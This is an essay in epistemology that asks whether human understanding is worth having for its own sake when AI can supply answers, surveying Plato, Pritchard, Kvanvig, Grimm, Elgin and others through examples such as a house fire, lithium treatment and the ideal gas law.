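# Is human understanding worth having for its own sake when AI can supply the answers?

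## What understanding is, and what it means to value it for its own sake

To understand something is to be able to see why it is so or how its parts fit together. Philosophers since Plato have asked why knowledge is worth more than true opinion, but few asked until recent decades what understanding is, and whether it is worth having for its own sake or only for what it brings. Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) have made the question practical, because if machines can supply correct answers, it is no longer obvious that people need to understand those answers.

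In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, the computer scientist Heidari and the philosopher Mohseni (2026) pose the problem by imagining an oracle that correctly answers any question anyone asks. It can supply a vaccine against a new virus, a computer-checkable proof of an old conjecture, or the structure of a protein that nobody has yet imaged. It gives no reasons, and people may be unable to work them out for themselves. Heidari and Mohseni think that people should use the answers, but that such a world would lack something, because nobody in it could explain why the vaccine works or carry on if the oracle disappeared.

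Those two complaints are separate. Being unable to carry on is a practical loss, and a more dependable oracle would reduce it. But even with an oracle that never failed and was always available, something might still be missing. If so, understanding has a value beyond its usefulness. Otherwise, it is only a means to right answers.

### From right answers to understanding

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard uses a house fire to show that someone can have the right answer without understanding it. A fire officer finds that faulty wiring burned down a family's house and tells the parents, one of whom tells their young child. The child now has a true belief from a reliable source, so on Pritchard's account the child knows why the house burned down. But the child may have no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. If asked what would have prevented the fire, or whether the neighbours' house is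 in danger too, the child could only repeat "faulty wiring".

The officer can answer both questions, and so has understanding-why, which means grasping why something is so well enough to explain it and to reason about similar cases. To "grasp" this is to see for oneself how facts depend on one another, rather than taking someone else's word that they do. A passer-by who sees the ruins knows only that the house burned down. The oracle's users are in the same position, and know less than the child, who can at least name the cause.

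A person can also understand a whole subject, which philosophers call objectual understanding. Jonathan Kvanvig, whose 2003 work shaped much of the later discussion, gives the presidency and politics as examples. Stephen Grimm describes the thing understood as a system whose parts depend on one another. Someone who understands plate tectonics can reason from sea-floor spreading to the positions of volcanoes and the heights of mountain ranges, and back again. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the example of a student who memorizes a stack of facts from a textbook. Such a student could recite every fact about the earth's crust without seeing how any of them relate.

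What does a grasp of why consist in? Alison Hills, a moral philosopher and epistemologist, answers with a list of abilities. On her view a person who understands why something happened has the link between cause and outcome "under your control", and can use it in six ways. Take a baker who stirs dried yeast into boiling water and gets a flat loaf. If she understands why the loaf is flat, she can do the following:

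1. Follow an explanation that someone else gives. A friend tells her that yeast is alive, that it gives off the gas that lifts the dough, and that boiling water kills it, and she can follow this.
2. Give the explanation in her own words.
3. Infer the outcome from the cause. When she sees another cook pour boiling water over yeast, she expects a flat loaf.
4. Infer a similar outcome from a similar cause. She expects yoghurt to stay runny if someone stirs the live culture into boiling milk.
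5. Work back from the outcome to its cause. Faced with the flat loaf, she picks out the water.
6. Work back in a similar case. Faced with the runny yoghurt, she picks out the hot milk.

A person who had only read that boiling water makes bread flat could manage the third and fifth by rote. The yoghurt case is harder because that sentence doesn't mention bacteria or milk. The abilities to adapt an explanation are therefore mainly what distinguish understanding-why from a well-remembered answer. They also explain why understanding comes in degrees. In another version of the house fire, one adult hears the cause from an extremely reliable source, and an electrician deduces it from the scene. Both know why the house burned down, but the electrician understands it better because she can apply the explanation to many more cases.

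Understanding requires more than the feeling of having got the point. Pritchard says that an owner who blames an arsonist for a fire that the wiring caused does not understand why the house burned down, however well the story fits together. Understanding a whole subject depends less strictly on truth. Catherine Elgin points out that Copernicus's theory was a large advance in understanding over the one it replaced, even though it wrongly had the earth going round the sun in a circle. Linda Zagzebski goes further and holds that a simplification can sometimes give people more understanding than a truth too complicated for them to use. Pritchard replies to such cases that a scientist can work with a simplification without believing it, as physicists use the ideal gas law knowing that no gas is ideal. His reply fits Copernicus less well, because Copernicus believed the orbits were circular. It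 seems safest to say that understanding a subject requires getting it broadly right but allows some error.

Philosophers also disagree about whether understanding is simply a kind of knowledge. Some say it is, and Hannon's *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding* traces their view back to Aristotle, for whom understanding why something is so means knowing its cause. On this view, a cook who knows that her eyes are watering because she is chopping onions understands why they are watering. On a simple reading of it, the child in the house fire understands after all. Pritchard, Hills and others think understanding requires more. French, German, Russian and several other languages have separate verbs for knowing why and understanding why, which gives them some support, though Hannon considers this evidence only suggestive.

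Hills also argues that someone can understand why something is true without knowing why. In her example, a reader learns from a history book that Napoleon was organized, tactically astute and ruthless, concludes that he was a great general, and can explain why. A trusted teacher who has an irrational dislike of Napoleon then denies that he was great, and the reader ignores the teacher. Hills thinks the reader still understands why Napoleon was great but no longer knows why, because ignoring a trustworthy source undermines the reader's justification. Hannon does not share the intuition, and he notes that Hills herself admits it sounds odd to credit someone with understanding why but not with knowing why.

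The house fire matters more than Napoleon for the question about machines, because the worry is about people who have knowledge without understanding, and Napoleon is meant to be a case of understanding without knowledge. It also matters little whether we call what the officer has "understanding" or "knowledge". A defender of Aristotle's view can say that the child knows too little about the cause, and that the officer has more knowledge, better connected. Everyone then agrees that the officer has something the child lacks, and can ask what it is worth.

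### Final, intrinsic and instrumental value

A thing has instrumental value if it is worth having for what it leads to, as a train ticket is, and final value if it is worth having for its own sake. Good health has both, so the many uses of understanding are no evidence against its final value. But they make that value hard to detect, because a person who prizes understanding may only be prizing its uses. Imagining an oracle helps separate the two, because the oracle would take over many of those uses.

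In much writing on AI, "intrinsic" value means what philosophers now often call "final" value. Heidari and Mohseni give three reasons for caring about understanding. The first, which they call intrinsic, is that understanding is a cognitive achievement, a success in thinking due to the thinker's own ability, and is valuable in its own right. The second, instrumental reason is that understanding lets a community foresee, diagnose and correct failures, including failures of the systems it relies on. The third is collective self-determination, since people cannot contest or correct what they do not understand.

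The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the usual definition of intrinsic value as the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake", following an older usage that treats the two phrases as equivalent. Korsgaard argues in *Two distinctions in goodness* (2012, first published in 1983) that they differ, because whether a thing is good as an end or as a means is a separate question from whether its goodness has its source in the thing itself.

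The best-known example of final value that is not intrinsic comes from Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*. They reserve "intrinsic" for value that depends only on a thing's internal properties, such as its parts and their arrangement. Their example is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge*, admirers prize the dress more than an exact replica. The replica has the same internal properties, so the extra value must come from the dress's history. Yet the admirers need not want the dress for any further purpose. If they are right to value it for its own sake, it has final value that is not intrinsic. An original painting and a perfect copy would be a similar case, and so would a wilderness that people value because no human has touched it.

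One might object that people value the dress only as a means of feeling connected to Diana. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that the wish for a connection may explain how the attitude arose without making it instrumental, since people who idolize Diana do not simply find her dress useful. Their reply shows that a person can coherently value a thing for its own sake because of where it came from, but not that anyone ought to.

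Suppose two people give the same correct explanation of the tides, but one worked it out and the other copied it down. If value can depend on history, the first person's explanation may be worth more for its own sake, even though the words are identical. Zagzebski offers an example on the other side, that a good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a reliable machine. Much of the later argument is about whether an answer is more like the coffee or the dress. Someone who doubts the dress example can instead count the working-out as part of what is valuable. They would then assess the whole achievement, which includes the effort and ability that produced the answer as well as the answer itself.

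A person can also believe that understanding has final value without believing that value exists independently of what people want. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen draw an analogy with chess, where the position on the board makes a move legal, although no move would be legal without the conventions of the game. Similarly, even if all value comes from human desires, people might still desire understanding for what it is rather than for what it gets them.

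### Present machines and the six positions

Present AI is some way from the oracle. Heidari and Mohseni report that AI systems now generate hypotheses, run analyses and write papers, and that recent results suggest they may come to do this better and faster than human researchers. They then assume that AI is already more accurate, less biased and more efficient at the core tasks of science. They call this assumption deliberately strong, and make it so that their argument will still hold as the systems improve. They also accept that people can often still comprehend what AI produces, but think heavy reliance on AI more readily erodes the ability to challenge a result and the skills to do the work without AI. So today, people commonly get answers from AI that they could follow or work out themselves but don't.

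Participants in the debate take six positions on the value of understanding, some of which are compatible. Heidari and Mohseni, for instance, treat understanding as both an achievement and a safeguard.

- Only results count, so understanding matters just as far as it delivers true answers and good outcomes; in Plato's example, a true opinion about the road to Larissa gets a traveller there as well as knowledge does.
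- Understanding is a better state to be in than knowledge, and a person who merely knows the answer still lacks something worth having.
- The value lies in working things out, and an answer from an oracle is no achievement of the person who asked for it.
- Understanding is part of a good life, and a life without it goes worse for the person living it, whatever else that life contains.
- Other people or machines can hold understanding on our behalf, as specialists already do for one another in any large science.
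- People need understanding in order to correct and govern what they rely on, and a society without it gradually gives up control to its machines.

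## The view that only correct results matter

The oldest argument for this view comes from Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates compares two men who might guide travellers to Larissa. One knows the way. The other has never been there but has the right opinion about which road to take. Socrates says the second man will be "just as good a guide" (Perseus Digital Library translation). Meno objects that a man with knowledge will always find the way, while a man with right opinion will find it only sometimes. Socrates answers that a man whose opinion is always right will always find it too. Meno then wonders why people prize knowledge more than right opinion, a question philosophers now call the Meno problem.

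Socrates replies by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which according to legend would run away unless someone fastened them. True opinions also slip away until their owner ties them down with "causal reasoning", by working out why they are true. This comes close to understanding-why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a road that at first seems to lead in the wrong direction. A traveller who knows the way is more likely to keep going than one with a mere true belief, who may lose confidence and turn back.

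Plato ranks knowledge above opinion, but for the practical reason that a fastened opinion stays. Socrates then repeats that right opinion is no less useful as a guide to action. A traveller with an oracle would not need to fasten his opinions, because he could ask again at every bend. Socrates also says that statesmen such as Themistocles governed by good opinion and so could not teach others to be like them. An oracle would remove that drawback too, since it could advise their successors just as well.

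### The swamping argument

Recent philosophers have turned Meno's puzzle into a more general argument. In *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good* (2003), Zagzebski argues that a reliable espresso maker is good only because espresso is good, so its reliability adds nothing to the espresso in the cup. Likewise, a garden is no less beautiful if an unreliable gardener planted it. In *Veritism and Epistemic Value* (2016), Pritchard asks whether anyone would pay more for one of two identical cups of coffee because it came from the more reliable machine. It seems nobody would have a reason to. Philosophers call this the swamping argument because the value of the coffee "swamps" the value of the machine's reliability.

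Applied to belief, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a property is valuable only as a means to some further good, and the thing that has the property already has that good, then the property adds no value to it.
2. In inquiry, properties such as reliability and justification are valuable only as means to true belief.
3. So knowledge is worth no more than mere true belief.

Someone who thinks only correct results matter can extend the argument to understanding. If understanding how vaccines work is valuable only because it helps people find vaccines that work, then it adds nothing once the oracle has supplied one, just as the reliability of the machine adds nothing to the coffee.

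Some philosophers reject the first premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection by Adam Carter and Benjamin Jarvis, who argue that anyone who accepts the premise should also accept that a property valuable only as a means adds nothing when the good it serves is absent. Justification would then add nothing to a true belief, which already has the good, or to a false belief, which lacks it. It would never make any belief better, which Carter and Jarvis find unacceptable. But someone who cares only about results can probably accept this conclusion. They can say that people should gather good evidence because doing so tends to produce true beliefs, without thinking that the evidence improves each individual belief.

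It also matters whether the further good is already there. Goldman and Olsson (2009), in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, compare two cases. In the first, a person keeps gold in a bank and holds a certificate for it. The certificate's value comes entirely from the gold, so it adds nothing to the gold's value. In the second, a person has a thousand dollars and a lottery ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning another thousand. The ticket is also valuable only because of money, but it adds value because the thousand it might win is separate from the thousand the person already has.

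Understanding is like the certificate when it gives us a reason to trust a vaccine that already works, and like the ticket when it helps us design the next one. So the swamping argument doesn't show that understanding is useless to somebody who has one right answer and will soon need another. The argument is most convincing when AI keeps supplying answers, because then the next vaccine will arrive whether or not anyone understood the last one.

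Zagzebski herself draws the opposite lesson from the espresso example. She starts from the conviction that knowledge is better than true belief, and infers that a belief cannot be related to a believer as coffee is to a machine. She thinks a belief is more like an act, which can be better or worse because of the motive behind it. A defender of results therefore needs independent support for the second premise of the swamping argument, because anyone who is surer that understanding has final value than that the premise is true will reject the premise.

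### Veritism

The second premise is veritism, the view that true belief is the one basic good of inquiry and everything else in inquiry is good as a means to it. Its best-known defender, Alvin Goldman, also holds that knowledge is roughly true belief produced by a reliable process. He faces the swamping problem directly because he wants to say that knowledge in this strict sense is worth more than true belief. Goldman and Olsson offer two replies.

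Goldman and Olsson's first reply returns to the road to Larissa. A driver who has to get past two forks uses a navigation system, which gives the right direction at the first. If the system is reliable, it will probably be right at the second too. If it was right by luck, the driver has no such advantage. Knowledge is therefore usually worth more than a belief that is merely true, because it makes further true beliefs likely. This depends on four conditions that ordinarily hold: similar problems come up again, the method is still available when they do, people reuse methods that have worked, and a method that is reliable in one situation tends to be reliable in similar ones. Goldman and Olsson accept that where these conditions don't hold, knowledge may have no extra value of this kind.

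Pritchard objects that Goldman and Olsson have shown the value of a reliable coffee maker, not of the coffee it makes. The machine is worth having because it will make good coffee tomorrow, but that doesn't improve today's coffee. Goldman and Olsson could reply that they are comparing the driver's whole situation in the two cases, and being the driver with the reliable system does seem better. But even if that reply works, it does little to show that understanding is valuable. A driver with a perfect navigation system has everything the reply counts as valuable, and may have no idea how the roads connect.

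Goldman and Olsson's second reply is that people can come to value for its own sake something they first valued as a means. They think this happened with good motives, which people valued at first because they regularly lead to good actions. People now think a good action done from a good motive is better than the same action done from a bad one. Reliable ways of forming beliefs may have come to be valued for their own sake in the same way. Pritchard compares this to a miser, who values money for its own sake and is mistaken to do so. If true belief is all that ultimately matters in inquiry, he says, then valuing reliability for itself is a kind of fetishism.

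Pritchard thinks veritists have a simpler reply. They can accept the conclusion and point out that it is narrow. Veritism is a view about what is good from the standpoint of inquiry. If it is true, knowledge is no better than true belief *from that standpoint*, but knowledge may still be better overall, for instance because it is more useful. A veritist can say the same about understanding.

Another difficulty for veritism is that many truths seem pointless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of someone who measures every grain of sand on a beach and someone who memorizes a foreign phone book without being able to use a telephone. Both gain many true beliefs that hardly seem worth having. *A solution, and a problem, for veritism* reports that veritists often reply that significant truths are worth much more than insignificant ones, and critics answer that what matters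 is then no longer truth as such.

Khalifa avoids some of this trouble in *Understanding, Truth, and Epistemic Goals* by changing the goal. He says science aims at true answers to *relevant* questions. A question can be relevant because scientists are curious about it, have a practical use for the answer, are obliged by their job to answer it, or need the answer to settle another question. This lets him give understanding a place within veritism. When scientists get an answer, they often ask follow-up questions, such as why it is so or why anyone should believe it. The more of these they answer correctly, the better they tend to understand. On this account, the fire officer and the child both have the truth about the cause of the fire, but the officer is better off because she can answer more questions about the fire.

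Khalifa also answers Elgin, who thinks that too strict a commitment to truth makes it hard to explain what is good about good science. Some derivations of the ideal gas law assume that the particles of a gas do not interact, which is false of real gases. Khalifa replies that physicists who use the assumption are asking why the law holds, not whether particles interact, and that the false assumption helps them reach a true answer. If he is right, a person can accept veritism and still want scientists to pursue understanding. *Understanding and veritism* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion, that truth can be the fundamental good of inquiry even if understanding is its proper goal.

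This makes veritism more plausible, but Khalifa presents his argument as a defence against objections, not a positive case for the view. The argument also leaves out part of what section one counted as understanding. If an oracle gave the child a complete list of true answers about the fire, the child could memorize them all and still be unable to work out the answer to a question not on the list. A veritist has to say that the ability to work out new answers is valuable only for the answers it would bring, so if the oracle can supply those too, the child lacks nothing that matters to inquiry. Many opponents of veritism would find that hard to accept.

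### Pleasure and desire

Veritism leaves open whether true beliefs are good for the people who have them. Pritchard thinks true belief is most plausibly valuable in general because it is useful, especially for achieving people's goals. Two well-known theories of well-being give understanding no special place among the goals worth achieving.

Hedonism is the theory that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and is free from suffering. On this view, understanding benefits people only if they enjoy it or it helps them get pleasure or avoid pain. Hedonists can still value it highly. John Stuart Mill held that the pleasures of the intellect are worth more than those of the body, but he valued them as pleasures.

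Hedonism also implies that mistaken understanding can be just as good for a person as correct understanding. If the owner who wrongly blames an arsonist gets as much satisfaction from her story as the true explanation would have given her, and nothing bad follows from the mistake, she is no worse off. So hedonism supports the claim that understanding is only a means, but it treats correct results as only a means too.

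On desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. These theories give understanding more value, because many people want to understand things, and a correct answer without an explanation would not give them what they want. The deluded owner might be worse off on this view even if she never finds out, because she wanted to know what really happened. But a person who doesn't want to understand loses nothing by not understanding. Some desire theorists look instead at what people would want if they were better informed, which could include more understanding than they actually seek. But if people who grew up with an oracle stopped caring about explanations, and would still not care after learning what they were missing, even these theorists would have to say that going without explanations did not make their lives worse.

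### Treatments that work without a known mechanism

A practical argument for the same view is that doctors have often used treatments successfully without knowing how they work. In 1949 the Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported that lithium calmed patients with mania. He had come to it through a mistaken theory that a poison in the patients' urine caused mania. Psychiatrists still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder, and researchers still disagree about how it works.

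General anaesthesia has an even longer history. The dentist William Morton publicly demonstrated ether in Boston in 1846, and surgeons adopted it quickly. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Charles Overton independently found that anaesthetics tend to be stronger the more readily they dissolve in oil. Pharmacologists could use this to estimate a new agent's strength without knowing what the drugs did to the brain. Researchers have since found proteins in nerve cells that many anaesthetics act on, but they still lack a full account of how this makes a person unconscious.

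Verified findings are results that people have checked, whether or not anyone can explain why they hold. Surgeons could see that ether worked without understanding it, and patients would have suffered terribly if surgeons had waited for an explanation. People now use predictive AI models in much the same way. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began routinely running a model trained on decades of past weather alongside its model built on the physics of the atmosphere. Forecasters can check the AI model's forecasts against the weather that follows, even if nobody can explain in physical terms how the model produced them.

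These cases show that people can reasonably rely on a result before they understand it. It is less clear that they could have managed without any understanding. Psychiatrists may not know how lithium relieves mania, but they know a good deal about how the body absorbs and removes it. They need that knowledge because an effective dose is not far below a toxic one.

### Prediction in new conditions

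Lithium also shows what can go wrong when conditions change. In the late 1940s, some Americans on low-salt diets used lithium chloride in place of table salt, and several died of lithium poisoning. The kidneys handle lithium much as they handle sodium, so they hold on to more of it when the body is short of salt. A doctor who understands this can see the danger when a patient starts a low-salt diet or loses salt through heavy vomiting, but one who knows only that a certain dose has been safe so far may miss it.

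A weather model trained on past weather could have a similar problem with a storm stronger than any in its data. Its success with ordinary storms may be weak evidence that it will forecast this one well. The last of Goldman and Olsson's four facts, that a method reliable in one situation will be reliable in similar ones, no longer holds. Someone who understands the physics may at least be able to say which parts of the forecast to doubt.

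A defender of results can accept all of this. If understanding improves predictions in new conditions, it improves results, which is why the defender values it. But the method that predicts best can change. Developers can test a model on unusual cases held back from its training data. If it predicts them better than people who rely on an explanation, the defender of results will rely on the model.

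This is a good reply, but it assumes that people can tell how new a situation is. Testing a model on past surprises gives limited assurance about how it will handle a different kind of surprise. People also have to know what to ask. A doctor who doesn't know that salt affects lithium may never ask about the patient's diet, even if she can consult an oracle. A defender of results can say that she should ask the oracle what else to ask. That works if the oracle is as good as described, but present AI systems are not, so even someone who cares only about results has reason to keep people who understand medicine and weather. A later section discusses whether people also need understanding to correct and govern such systems.

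### Asking why after the practical question is settled

People often want an explanation even when it can't help them. A family may want to know why a relative died, even if nobody could have prevented the death and nobody else is at risk. Many people want to know why the dinosaurs died out, and would still want to know if the answer had no use. If understanding is valuable only as a means, it is not obvious what end it serves in these cases.

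Veritists can reply that the answer to a why-question is a correct result. On Khalifa's account, curiosity is enough to make a question relevant, so a true answer to an idle question can be worth having. This also explains why one answer often isn't enough. A child who hears that faulty wiring caused the fire may ask what was wrong with the wiring, and then why that would start a fire. The child may simply want several true answers. But people sometimes have the whole explanation and still want to see how it fits together. A student may be able to repeat every line of a proof and still feel that she doesn't understand it. She doesn't seem to lack true statements. A veritist might say that she is looking for one more truth, about how the lines depend on one another, but she may already be able to recite that too.

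Goldman and Olsson's second reply suggests a different explanation for the wish to understand useless things. Asking why has been so useful that people may have come to value the answers for their own sake, as a miser values money. Goldman and Olsson defend this kind of psychological explanation by pointing out that philosophers' evidence about value consists largely of intuitions, which may not simply reflect facts about what is valuable. So this wish may come only from how people learned to think, and may not show that understanding has final value. Hedonists can add that unsatisfied curiosity is unpleasant and satisfying it is pleasant.

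This is probably the best reply, but it is risky for veritists. True beliefs have been useful too, so the same story could explain why people value truth for its own sake. If the story is a reason to doubt that understanding has final value, it seems an equally good reason to doubt that truth does. Someone who values truth only for its practical benefits can accept this, but it is harder for veritists to accept, because curiosity about useless truths is one of their main reasons for thinking true belief is worth having for its own sake.

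## The view that understanding is worth more than knowledge

Some philosophers say that a student who can recite a whole proof but still isn't satisfied wants understanding, and that understanding is a better state than knowledge. Pritchard writes that "we would surely rather understand than merely know".

That preference doesn't settle much by itself. Understanding is usually more useful than a bare fact, and it is rarer. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kvanvig observes that people ordinarily think of it as a milestone reached only after long effort to acquire knowledge. But being useful or rare doesn't make understanding valuable for its own sake, and neither does the effort it takes, since memorizing a foreign phone book also takes long effort. Anyone who holds this view has to say what understanding adds to knowledge, and why that addition would be worth having even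 if it were easy to get and had no use.

### How philosophers came to ask about understanding

The word "epistemology", the usual name for the theory of knowledge, comes from the Greek *episteme*. Grimm (2011), in *The Value of Understanding*, reports that several scholars would translate *episteme* as something closer to "understanding", because the Greeks prized seeing how the parts of the world are systematically related. Later philosophers turned to narrower questions, such as what it takes to know that the bank will be open on Saturday. They may have done so because sceptics had cast doubt on even such ordinary beliefs, or because they got stuck trying to define knowledge.

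Philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief. Suppose a woman looks at a clock at two o'clock and it shows the right time, but only because it stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief about the time is true and justified, but many philosophers would say that she doesn't know the time, because she is right by luck. Edmund Gettier published cases like this in 1963, and philosophers spent the following decades looking for a further condition that would exclude them. As the proposals multiplied, some began to ask which good qualities of a belief are worth wanting. Elgin, Zagzebski, Kvanvig and Pritchard all came to think that the field had neglected one of the main things people want from inquiry, making sense of the world.

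Defenders of this view don't need to claim that every piece of understanding is worth more than every piece of knowledge. Understanding why a feather fell in one direction rather than another is not obviously worth more than knowing that God exists, if God does exist. Grimm thinks it is fairer to compare two people who know the same fact. One pupil knows that force equals mass times acceleration because her teacher told her. Another can also work out what happens to a trolley's acceleration if someone doubles its mass and pushes just as hard. Teachers see the difference when a class does well on test questions that ask for the law and badly on questions that ask pupils to use it.

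### Kvanvig's argument and the Comanche example

Kvanvig (2003) asks whether every ingredient of knowledge adds to its value. *Review Essay on Jonathan Kvanvig's The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (DePaul and Grimm, 2007) sets out his answer. He thinks that truth is worth having, and that justification and forming a belief in an intellectually virtuous way each add value even when the belief is already true. But someone can have all of these and still be right by luck, so knowledge needs another ingredient to rule luck out. Kvanvig observes that the better a condition does this, the more complicated and ad hoc it becomes, and he sees no reason to want our beliefs to meet it. If he is right, a person can have everything that makes knowledge worth having without having knowledge.

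Kvanvig thinks understanding is worth more than knowledge because it requires only that the connections be real and that the person see them. He thinks that both are worth having and that luck doesn't matter. In his example, a reader learns from a book why the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America from the late seventeenth century to the late nineteenth. Everything she believes about this is true, and she can answer every relevant question correctly. If her beliefs are true only by accident, he says, she lacks knowledge but still understands.

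Pritchard distinguishes two versions of the accident. The book might be a collection of rumours that happen to be true, or a sound work of scholarship that she happened to take from a shelf of worthless books. He thinks that she gains understanding from the sound book but not from the rumours. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge*, argues that understanding and knowledge go together in both cases.

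DePaul and Grimm give a clearer example, in which a sports reporter invents his World Cup reports. He writes that the United States beat Italy 2–1, and that the winning goal went in because the Italian goalkeeper slipped in the mud. By chance, that is what happened. A reader who believes him sees a real connection between the slip and the goal. But she would have believed him just as readily if he had written that Italy scored the winner in the same way. She doesn't seem to understand why the goal went in. Someone who believed a fluent explanation that a chatbot had made up, but that happened to be right, would be in the same position.

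There is also some evidence that ordinary speakers treat knowledge and understanding alike. Hannon describes an experiment by Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo (2018) about a woman called Becky, who sees a blacksmith hit a chestnut and the chestnut explode. In one version, the blow caused the explosion. In another, the heat of the anvil did. In a third, the blacksmith usually strikes after the heat has burst the chestnut, but this time he strikes early and the blow bursts it, so Becky is right by luck. In a fourth, she has a hallucination that happens to match the facts. Some participants judged whether Becky had knowledge and others whether she had understanding, and their ratings didn't differ significantly in any version. Luck made little difference to either judgement. The result counts against Kvanvig's contrast, but it also casts doubt on the common view among philosophers that luck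 destroys knowledge.

Kvanvig's claim about knowledge has a separate problem. DePaul and Grimm object that a thing can be good even if nobody could tell this from an accurate analysis of it. A perfume's chemical formula, for instance, gives most people no hint that the perfume smells pleasant. Timothy Williamson, by contrast with Kvanvig, is sure that knowledge is especially valuable, and he infers from the same untidy definitions that nobody can break it down into ingredients.

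If understanding also needs a condition to rule out luck, Kvanvig's argument counts against understanding as much as against knowledge. If needing an untidy condition doesn't count against a thing's value, he hasn't shown that knowledge is worth no more than some of its parts. Even if understanding could be gained by luck, that wouldn't make it better than knowledge, only different and perhaps easier to get from unreliable books.

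Kvanvig's remaining claim is that seeing how truths fit together has value beyond that of the truths themselves. A veritist will say it is valuable only because it leads to more truths. To answer this, Kvanvig's side has to explain what is good about seeing the connections apart from the truths it leads to.

### Transparency, curiosity and mirroring

Someone may know a thing without knowing that she knows it, but Zagzebski thinks it is "impossible to understand without understanding one understands". If she is right, people who understand something can be sure for themselves that they do, and a sceptic will find it harder to persuade them otherwise.

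But people have often felt sure of connections that weren't there, such as the supposed link between black bile and melancholy, an example from the philosopher J. D. Trout. A person may also have a correct view of her own psychological defences and be unsure whether she understands them. Grimm suggests that people can still be sure how the parts of their own picture of the world are supposed to depend on one another, and whether that picture makes sense of their experience. He calls this subjective understanding and thinks that people may want it for its own sake. That is plausible, because making sense of something is often a pleasure and a relief. But a believer in black bile can have as much subjective understanding as a modern psychiatrist, so it can't be what makes real understanding better than knowledge.

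Kvanvig (2013), in the later paper *Curiosity and the response-dependent special value of understanding*, argues that understanding has a special value because of its connection with curiosity. He uses "curiosity" broadly enough to include turning round to see what made a noise. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his argument is that if the ordinary working of the mind includes a drive to pursue something, that thing has value because of its place in that working. Kvanvig thinks the goal of curiosity is understanding of a subject. When people feel they have put the pieces of an intellectual puzzle together, they have an "aha" experience and stop inquiring.

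The noise is an awkward example for him, because a person who turns round and sees a fallen book usually has what she wanted, and she has gained only a fact. Grimm also suspects that the argument runs backwards, and that people may want to make sense of things because it is good to do so. And he doubts that an "aha" shows when to stop inquiring. Someone who suddenly sees how to join nine dots with four straight lines has finished, but someone who suddenly sees how the stars might govern people's fortunes has at best found a candidate explanation and should keep looking. An appetite for sugar is also part of the body's ordinary working, and it hardly shows that sugar is worth having for its own sake. So curiosity gives some evidence that people want understanding for more than its uses, but not that they are right to.

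Grimm himself proposes that a mind that understands mirrors the world more deeply. A pupil can take Newton's law on trust and so accept a true sentence. If she also grasps the law, she can see how a change in mass would change the acceleration, so her thinking shares some of the structure of what she is thinking about.

He illustrates the difference with Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue between Achilles and the Tortoise. The Tortoise accepts the premises of a simple argument but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. Achilles asks him to accept one more premise, which says that if the others are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts it but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. Achilles then needs another premise to link the longer list of premises to the conclusion, and so on without end. The Tortoise accepts more and more truths without ever seeing how they connect.

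Mirroring is the most promising of these arguments for final value because it explains, without appealing to usefulness, why understanding would be better than knowing the same fact. But it works only if having a mind that accurately reflects the world is good for its own sake, which someone who cares only about practical results will not grant. Grimm himself admits there is more reason to doubt that people value understanding for its deeper mirroring than to doubt that they value it for helping them predict and control the world.

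Veritists will find the assumption harder to reject. If a true belief is good because it gets the world right, then a grasp of how things depend on one another seems good for the same reason. Grimm suggests that veritists should widen their basic good from true belief to having a mind that accurately reflects the world. *The Epistemic Value of Understanding-why* (Hu, 2021) defends veritism against the charge that it cannot explain why understanding-why is valuable. If either Grimm or Hu is right, anyone who thinks truth has final value has good reason to think understanding does too.

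The mirroring argument doesn't explain why the mirroring must happen in a human mind. A computer model may mirror the structure of the atmosphere better than any forecaster's mind does. The gears of a mechanical model of the solar system mirror how the planets move relative to one another, but nobody thinks the gears are better off for it. Perhaps mirroring is good only in a being that is aware of what it mirrors, but then some of the value comes from the awareness.

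### Elgin's useful falsehoods

A mirror should be accurate, but people often understand things with the help of statements that aren't true. Elgin calls these "felicitous falsehoods". One of her examples is the ideal gas law,

$$PV = nRT,$$

where *P* is the pressure of a gas, *V* its volume, *n* the amount of gas, *T* its absolute temperature and *R* a constant. The law describes a gas whose molecules take up almost no room and don't attract one another. No such gas exists, but air at everyday pressures comes close. The law also makes it easy to see why a bicycle tyre gets harder in the sun. The amount of air in the tyre stays the same and the volume hardly changes, so when the temperature goes up, the pressure has to go up too.

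A table that listed the exact pressure of every real gas at every temperature and volume would be more accurate than the law on every line. Someone who had only the table could look up the pressure in the tyre, but might never notice that thousands of the entries follow one simple pattern. Elgin concludes that an account of understanding that requires truth cannot do justice to science. She makes a similar point about a second-grader who believes that humans descended from apes. On a more careful account, humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not strictly an ape, but the child still understands something that a child who denies evolution does not.

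Kvanvig allows errors about minor points but not central ones, so he would have to deny that the second-grader understands human evolution. Hannon is less strict and replies, much as Khalifa does, that a falsehood can help people understand something true. People need such simplifications because their minds are limited and cannot, for example, follow every molecule at once.

If Hannon is right, the falsehood has only instrumental value, and a machine could supply it with a warning attached. "Most gases at ordinary pressures behave roughly as if their molecules didn't attract one another" is true, so the store could include it. Elgin's examples therefore don't show that a store of correct answers must leave understanding out. They do show that counting the truths in a store, or checking the accuracy of each line, can't measure how much understanding it gives people, because people might understand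 far more from one store than from another that is equally accurate.

### The objection that understanding is only more knowledge

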